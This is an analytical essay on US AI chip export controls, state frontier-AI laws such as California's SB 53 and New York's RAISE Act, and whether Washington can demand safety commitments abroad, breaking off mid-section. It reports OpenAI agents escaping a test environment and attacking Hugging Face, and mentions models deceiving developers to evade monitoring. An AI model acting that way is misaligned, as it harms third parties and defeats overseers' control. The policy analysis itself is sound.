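# Demanding AI safety commitments abroad without binding frontier rules at home

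## What the United States asks of foreign chip buyers

The United States controls the export of the specialised chips on which companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and American export law applies to them even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. Because Washington can refuse a sale, it can also attach conditions to one. Some writers on AI policy want it to use this power for safety, by requiring countries that receive American chips to test the models they train on them, report accidents or keep training within limits. Critics answer that Washington cannot credibly ask this of others while it requires little of the kind from its own developers.

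US export rules of the past two years place heavy demands on foreign chip buyers, but nearly all of those demands concern who may hold the chips or use their computing power.

### Training, chips and licences

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, computers run text through the function, measure how far its output falls from the right answer, adjust every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeat. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with a trillion weights that trains on seventeen trillion tokens therefore needs about

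6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and frontier training is the computation that produces one. Lawmakers often try to identify frontier training by its total number of operations, and have used 10^26 as a threshold.

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for this work since 2022, performs just under 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Developers get there in months by linking tens of thousands of these chips, and ordinary processors are too slow to replace them. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2024) made the now familiar argument that chips are a convenient point of control because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from particular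 buyers, officials can count them, and very few firms can make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on chips. Where its regulations require a licence, the seller must apply before shipping, and the bureau may approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it. The bureau sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the states under an American arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 contains favoured partners, whose buyers can receive many controlled goods under standing exceptions without a separate application. After export, moving a chip to a third country, or handing it to someone else in the same country, can require a fresh licence.

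A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, covering sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, illustrates the conditions attached to export licences. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. An independent tester must also check the chips' performance before export, but the test does not cover the models that the buyer will train on them.

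All of these are security terms. A security commitment is a promise to keep chips, computing power or model files from unauthorised parties. A safety commitment is a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, to report the results and any incidents, or to limit training or release. A data centre could keep all its security commitments by guarding its halls, screening its customers and accounting for every chip. An approved customer could still train a model there that gives a novice usable instructions for growing a pathogen, and release it untested, without breaching those terms. Safety commitments do not guarantee security either, since a developer can test a model carefully and still have its weights stolen.

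Official language sometimes blurs the distinction between safety and security. In 2024 the bureau opened a fast track for pre-vetted foreign data centres, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure the US government that technology received under the programme would be "safe and secure". That assurance covers the hardware, so "safe" here means something close to "guarded".

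### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious US attempt to govern the global chip trade was never enforced. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and created one for the weights of certain closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold for these models as 10^26 training operations.

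Whether a buyer could get chips depended mostly on its country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists eighteen allies whose buyers could receive chips under an exception, including ten of the European Union's twenty-seven members. Applications for China and the other embargoed states faced a presumption of denial. For all other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the bureau would presume approval up to a fixed national allocation for 2025 to 2027 and presume denial beyond it. The paper notes that India and the Solomon Islands would receive the same allocation. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes another exception that allowed small orders without a licence, up to a yearly ceiling for each recipient.

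The language of this rule came closer to safety than that of any other rule discussed here. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises its purpose as giving the most advanced models and large chip clusters to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". Its instruments (licences, a list of allies, national allocations, a small-order exception) all regulate where chips and weights go. If the mitigations included a duty about how models behave, no foreign buyer ever came under it. Most of the obligations were to begin on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

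### The Gulf agreements and the new status of the UAE

The United States then made deals with individual governments. In May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf, it agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a state-owned Saudi company, announced large purchases of American chips. Broadly, the UAE would get access to chips in exchange for investing in the United States and better protecting American technology against diversion, meaning its transfer to someone other than the approved buyer. In November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and the Emirati company G42, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

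The UAE then received much better terms. The rule of July 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the country out of two groups that carry restrictions related to chemical, biological and missile technology, and put it into A:5. Advanced chips got separate treatment. The licence requirement for them remains, except where every final recipient is an approved body:

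- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, whose approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* rightly disputes press reports that the rule made such goods licence-free for the whole country. Only companies approved by name have access. Any other company must apply to the bureau, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within thirty days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The bureau says it will weigh national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's capacity to comply and its record. G42 and Core42 are already on the list,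 but they must apply through the same procedure to stay on it if they have not become American companies by the April date.

The rule does not address model testing, incident reporting or limits on training. Under its terms, an approved recipient could train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi without having to give the US government any evaluation of it. The bureau justifies the new status by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its export control system and its investments in the United States, which the bureau values at over a trillion dollars.

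### The rule of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the pressing question in Washington was how Chinese companies kept getting American computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese firm that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore also legally rent one in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

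The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where older rules use "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another embargoed state. Data centres that already supplied such customers at that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the shipper files reports.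 It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This is the bureau's measure of computing capacity, and for a single chip it is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. For an H100 that gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP,

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760. A data centre thus crosses the line when it makes more than about 760 H100s available to companies from embargoed states, which is some 95 servers of the usual eight-chip kind. Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out that an operator cannot simply divide the load between sites, because the bureau adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

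The AI Diffusion Rule used the same unit for its allocation and its small-order ceiling, so the three figures are easy to compare. The last column gives the time such a cluster would need to perform 10^26 operations if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed.

| Threshold | TPP | H100s, roughly | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access by companies from embargoed states (2026) | 12,000,000 | 760 | 4.2 years |
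| Small orders, per recipient and year (2025, repealed) | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 1.9 years |
| National allocation for 2025 to 2027 (2025, repealed) | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 23 days |

Real clusters run well below full speed, so training would actually take two or three times longer, although using lower precision recovers some of the lost speed. Either way, a Chinese company that stays under the November threshold cannot complete a frontier-scale training run at one data centre in a useful time. It can still fine-tune an existing model or serve one to a fair number of users.

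The rule does limit training in one sense. The bureau says it means to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It gives reasons that a safety researcher would recognise, warning of models that could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. But whether the limit applies depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. The new control requires a licence to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer with exemplary testing, but not to a Norwegian developer that tests nothing. The purpose of the computation matters only for commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, which the bureau exempts because it does not regard them as the same threat to national security.

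The duties that come with the control fit this aim. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. The party that ships the chips submits the reports that accompany the American exemption. The Commerce Department also warns recipient governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a less favourable country group. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule nor its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions a duty to evaluate models, report incidents or limit training for safety reasons. Even the dispute inside the administration, in which the Treasury accused the Commerce Department of stalling, was about how quickly to close off Chinese access.

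A large share of the chip trade is not subject to such demands. Now that the worldwide licence requirement is gone, a buyer in most allied countries can order advanced chips without a licence if it does not serve customers from embargoed states, so officials have no licence to attach conditions to.

### Proposals for safety terms

Safety conditions on chip sales exist mainly as a policy idea. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, set out a detailed version in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s programme that offered US civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, share the benefits of safe systems, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting those rules. The United States would have to adopt the same domestic regulation as every other member, so the plan as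 O'Keefe describes it contains no double standard.

The bureau could impose safety requirements on foreign buyers alone, largely through its existing export rules. As a condition of a place on the Emirati list, it could require companies to test each frontier model before release and send the results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. It could also require approved companies to report serious incidents within a set number of days, or to give notice before a training run above some number of operations. Washington could add such terms when the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire next April. The November rule calls for case-by-case review of licence applications, which also leaves officials room to negotiate conditions.

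Safety terms would be harder to check than the terms now in force. Inspectors can count chips and data centre operators can identify their customers, but this information doesn't show whether a developer looked for dangerous capabilities or what it did about any it found. To learn that, the US government would need access to the developer's tests and staff. This would be far more intrusive than anything it now demands of foreign buyers, and would raise the question of whether American developers give the same access.

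### The charge, set out in premises

The protests that greeted American chip policy in 2025 were largely about access. Allies left off the list of eighteen wanted to know why their neighbours were on it, and exporters disliked the allocations. An objection to safety conditions in particular goes a step further, and it is best treated as a reconstruction, assembled from the general complaint of unequal treatment and from the prospect of one-way terms. In its plainest form it runs:

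1. The United States demands, or should demand, safety commitments from foreign buyers of its chips.
2. The United States does not bind its own frontier developers likewise.
3. A state may not demand of others what it does not accept itself, or cannot do so effectively.
4. So the United States may not demand safety commitments from foreign buyers, or cannot do so effectively.

Premise 1 depends mostly on the words "or should". It is close to false as a description of current policy, since the terms Washington has published are about security. If it is a recommendation, it describes what O'Keefe and others might want, and the argument becomes a warning about a policy the United States has yet to adopt. A critic of the existing terms would do better to compare the security rules imposed abroad with those at home. For example, Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may lawfully build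 data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, while a Malaysian operator now needs a licence for a similar arrangement.

Premise 3 runs together three complaints that call for different evidence and different remedies.

The *hypocrisy* objection faults the government making the demand. On this view, a government that will not accept a duty itself has lost its standing to press that duty on others. The objection can be sound even when the foreign buyer ought to test frontier models, and the government could answer it by changing its conduct at home without altering its terms abroad.

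The complaint of *unfair treatment* compares the developers. If a company in Abu Dhabi and a company in California train equally dangerous models on the same chips, and only the one in Abu Dhabi must test its models, the Emirati company has a grievance unless some relevant difference justifies the stricter rule. A government that openly holds foreigners to a stricter rule can avoid the charge of hypocrisy and still treat them unfairly.

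*Lost credibility.* The third complaint is a prediction about how foreign governments will react when they see no comparable duty in America. They would conclude that the demand is a pretext for commercial advantage, or that Washington will drop it when a large enough sale is at stake, and would then comply only on paper or buy elsewhere. Moral argument cannot settle whether this prediction is right, because governments may distrust a fair demand, or give in to an unfair one if they have no other source of chips.

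Premise 2 is a factual claim, and it has quickly become dated. Several American states now have laws on frontier models, and federal officials have restricted the release of some models even though no statute requires a licence.

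## What American frontier developers owe at home

For most of 2025, few people could have disputed premise 2, that the United States does not bind its own frontier developers as it would bind foreign ones. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office, and no state had a law on frontier models. How far the premise still holds after the new state laws and federal restrictions depends on which duty is meant and what counts as binding.

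### Duties, contracts, threats and promises

A *binding duty* is a legal obligation that an authority can enforce with a penalty or a prohibition. It applies whether or not the developer agrees to it.

A *contractual duty* binds only the companies that sign the contract, and only while it lasts. Developers that sell to the American military and intelligence agencies take on such duties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs those agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A developer that does not want the business can ignore the requirement. Safety terms on chip sales abroad would work similarly. A foreign company could avoid them by not buying American chips, but one that bought the chips and then broke the terms could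 face penalties under export law.

An *official request backed by a threat* creates no legal obligation. The developer complies because the official could use some other power to hurt it. Outsiders have trouble identifying such cases because the official may leave the threat unspoken and the developer may have its own reasons to agree.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little beyond its reputation. But a statute can make the promise binding by penalising the company for departing from its own published policy while that policy is in effect. California's law works largely in this way.

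### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the AI Diffusion Rule used for model weights. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

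Every covered developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, giving its release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

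Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they look for dangerous capabilities, what they will do if they find them and how they protect unreleased weights. Each company chooses its own tests and decides how much risk to accept, but once it publishes the framework, the state can fine the company for not following it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose control of a model many times and have nothing to report if nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not arise in a test designed to provoke it.

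California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, with about $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours. It also tied fines to the cost of the computing used in training, at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A developer that spent $100 million on a training run would have faced a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation.

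New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, binds nobody until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments became law in March 2026 and replaced much of the text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill covered models that passed both the 10^26 threshold and a training cost of $100 million, while the final version adopts California's definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency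 reports.

New York remains stricter on some points. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The rulemaking power may matter more in the long run, because the office can adapt the duties to new models without waiting for the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations as $3 million.

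Illinois has enacted the third law, S.B. 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a free-market think tank, approves of this approach because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the Californian law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. They think California still has to strengthen the evaluators who would do the checking and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

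Neither California nor New York requires a particular test, sets a passing score for models, or limits the size of a training run. New York came closest to a ban. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

These laws do not single out American companies. New York's covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a large enough Emirati developer that offered its model to New Yorkers would owe the same reports as OpenAI. A foreign company that complains of unequal treatment has to account for these laws, because they impose real duties on its American competitors. But the federal government, which controls chip exports, has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes,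 so a foreign government can still accuse Washington of hypocrisy.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models, running as agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

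The complaint's title page cites two provisions that are older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind: section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, on unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, which suits the allegation that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it described its test environments as secure and closely monitored. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop an activity that endangers the community at large, here the testing of dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

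The narrow definition of a critical safety incident may help explain this choice, since the Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody. The remedies probably matter too, because SB 53's fines are negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, whereas a nuisance claim can lead to a court order changing how it tests. SB 53 could still enter the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under section 17200, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that private plaintiffs in a class action over the same attack already rely on SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

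The case also illustrates how little a state can learn from a company that resists. Bonta's office had issued subpoenas, and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes its complaint that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the attorney general of OpenAI's home state could not get a full list of incidents even with the legal power to demand documents. American officials seeking such a list from a developer in Abu Dhabi would have weaker powers.

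### Testing agreements and the June order

Federal law contained a reporting duty for a time. President Biden's order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the basis for the duty, and neither Congress nor the administration has replaced it.

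Since then, federal testing has relied mainly on agreements with developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, had already arranged with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these arrangements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for publishing the testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) recounts that in early 2026 the department announced agreements with frontier developers for CAISI to test models before release. Companies take on these obligations by signing, and neither account mentions a penalty for withdrawing.

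The pressure for something firmer came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at hacking alarmed officials when it was announced in April 2026. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models and invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime. Trump's supporters were divided, and days earlier the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

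Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, sets up the review in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on falls into this class.
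3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the two sides choose together.

Those 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The period is still much shorter than the 90 days whose drawbacks Frazier and Rozenshtein weighed when they discussed the leaked draft. The review is also narrow in subject, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

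Defenders of the order's voluntary character rely on section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service accordingly describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. However, the disclaimer only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a power to license. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

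### The export controls on Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 preview

Ten days later, on 12 June, the department used it to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, which forced both out of public access. Export controls concern transfers to foreigners, but a public online model also serves people abroad, which is presumably why the controls shut out Americans too. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from August, does not explain when or on what terms the controls ended.

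OpenAI, the other leading developer, soon complied with a government request without any formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it said publicly that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

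The two cases differ legally. Anthropic faced a binding prohibition, since export controls carry penalties, although the department imposed it on particular models and under a law that Congress did not write for this purpose. OpenAI received a request that it could have refused, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every later model.

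Anthropic's troubles with the government complicate that reading. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". The controls may have been a response to a dangerous model, part of this fight, or both. The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A foreign government could learn little from the case about what Washington regards as unsafe, because nobody outside can separate the two motives.

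### The unpublished framework and the accord

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order called for, but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. So an American company may have to meet a standard that its competitors, its customers and Congress cannot read.

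Next, on 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public but loose agreement on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking into or entering other systems in unintended ways. They also promised robust internal controls and a board committee to review them. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump described the agreement as "morally binding".

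A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then took over the subject. It adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It worded this as a command but did not attach a penalty.

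On 3 December, the task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

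The auditor deadline has no legal force. It implements an accord that lacks any enforcement mechanism, and no statute or regulation backs it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news site that first reported the dates, calling the accord "nonbinding". A company without an auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the White House but no law. A company could also meet the deadline without undergoing much of an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

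Although the promise was made to Washington, state law could still give it some force indirectly in two ways. If a large developer includes the audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine the developer for failing to carry it out. A company that advertises an independent audit it never commissioned would risk the kind of claim that Bonta is now bringing over OpenAI's earlier assurances.

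### Licensing or voluntary review

Critics on the left and right see a licensing system in these steps. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no single step amounts to one but that together they do, because the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In May, Sacks conveyed a similar fear from the right. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, worried about the absence of formal rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote him describing government access through private channels as "opaque and essentially lawless". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by lawyers at Ropes & Gray, is more measured. It calls the June order voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it creates, including the NSA's classified tests and a government-managed review period.

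The opposite reading starts from the text of the order, which calls the framework voluntary, disclaims licensing and provides no penalty for a developer that stays away. The September accord was also a set of promises. If officials had wanted a licence requirement, they could have asked Congress for one. Instead, the president has continued to oppose federal legislation while several bills are pending.

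The two readings address different questions, what the law requires and whether participation is voluntary in practice, and the text settles only the first. A good test of the second would be a developer refusing a request and releasing a powerful model anyway, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done this. Their experience in June and July supports the phrase "de facto licensing" for models with exceptional hacking skills, though two companies in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. American developers have also been subject to this control without the published standard, fixed decision time and right of appeal that a proper licensing regime would give them.

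### Duty by duty

The table sorts these obligations by the three things a safety commitment might require. The last column also includes companies' agreements with the government and promises to it, because these depend on the same relationship as the government's requests. "Empty" means that no general obligation or comparable pressure has appeared.

| Duty | State law | Federal law | Federal pressure |
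|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Large developers assess catastrophic risk by their own methods and publish the results (California; New York from 2027) | Empty | CAISI agreements; review of up to 30 days for models with strong hacking skills; outside auditor by 31 December |
| Reporting | Transparency reports; critical incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York from 2027); incident reports also in Illinois | Empty | Task force's demand that developers report incidents |
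| Restricting training | Empty | Empty for training; export controls removed two models from public access in June 2026 | Empty for training; request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |

For *testing*, premise 2 is true of federal law and partly false of state law. California requires its large developers to look for catastrophic risks and publish what they find, but lets them decide how. If the US government asked only that of a foreign buyer, it would be asking for what leading American companies are already legally required to do. Requiring the buyer to submit each model to CAISI before release, however, would make mandatory abroad what American developers do by agreement.

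The premise that American frontier developers face no binding rules at home is weakest on reporting, where it is false. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers above California's thresholds must publish reports and disclose critical incidents or face fines, and from January New York will require those incident reports sooner. A critic can still object that the fines are small, the definition of an incident is narrow and the federal government has no such rule.

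The premise holds in full for *restricting training*. No state or federal law caps a training run or requires permission to begin one, and officials have not informally pressed developers to limit training either. Some developers have spoken of slowing down, but only voluntarily. A chip licence that limited how large a model a foreign buyer could train for safety reasons would therefore have no counterpart at home. The premise holds less well for release. In June the federal government removed two American models from public access and delayed a third, whereas the published terms for approved chip buyers in the Emirates give it no say over when those buyers release a model.

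## Legitimacy and the charge of hypocrisy

Where American law imposes no duty, as with limits on training, the charge of hypocrisy rests on premise 3, that a state may not demand of others what it does not accept itself. Philosophical work on legitimacy and on standing bears on this premise. *Legitimacy* is the right to make a demand or rule that others have moral reason to respect. *Standing* is a party's entitlement to blame others or make demands of them, which its own conduct may undermine. The two need separate treatment because a government may have a legitimate rule to enforce but lack the standing to blame others for breaking it.

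### The right to make a rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules apply across borders. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. Ruling, for them, includes issuing rules and penalizing disobedience or rewarding compliance. A testing condition on chip exports fits this description well enough, although they wrote about institutions that many states create together, and the Bureau of Industry and Security answers to only one state.

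In their account, the right to rule has two parts. The institution must be morally justified in making rules and pressing others to follow them. The people subject to the rules must also have reasons to comply that do not depend on their opinion of each rule, as club members do once they have agreed to the club's rules. Reglitz (2015), in *Political legitimacy without a claim*, likewise distinguishes an authority's permission to make rules from its subjects' moral reasons to obey them. Washington might do nothing wrong by setting a testing condition, but a foreign developer might have no reason to honour it except that it wants the chips.

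A testing condition can be legal without being legitimate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department wide power over exports, so American courts might well uphold such a condition, but their approval would not give anyone in Abu Dhabi a moral reason to respect it. Washington's power to secure agreement is even weaker evidence of legitimacy, because a country with no other source of chips might promise almost anything to get them. A legitimate condition could still be a mistake, for example if it drove buyers to a supplier that required no tests.

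Buchanan and Keohane also set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and anyone who refused to support imperfect institutions would have few left to help improve matters. A foreign developer that thinks an American rule is somewhat unfair may therefore still have reason to follow it while pressing for a change.

### Consent, refusal and harm to others

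Consent is the most familiar reason one state might have the right to make such a demand of companies in another. A company that signs a contract with a testing clause has promised to test, and that promise gives it a reason to comply even if it later decides the tests are pointless.

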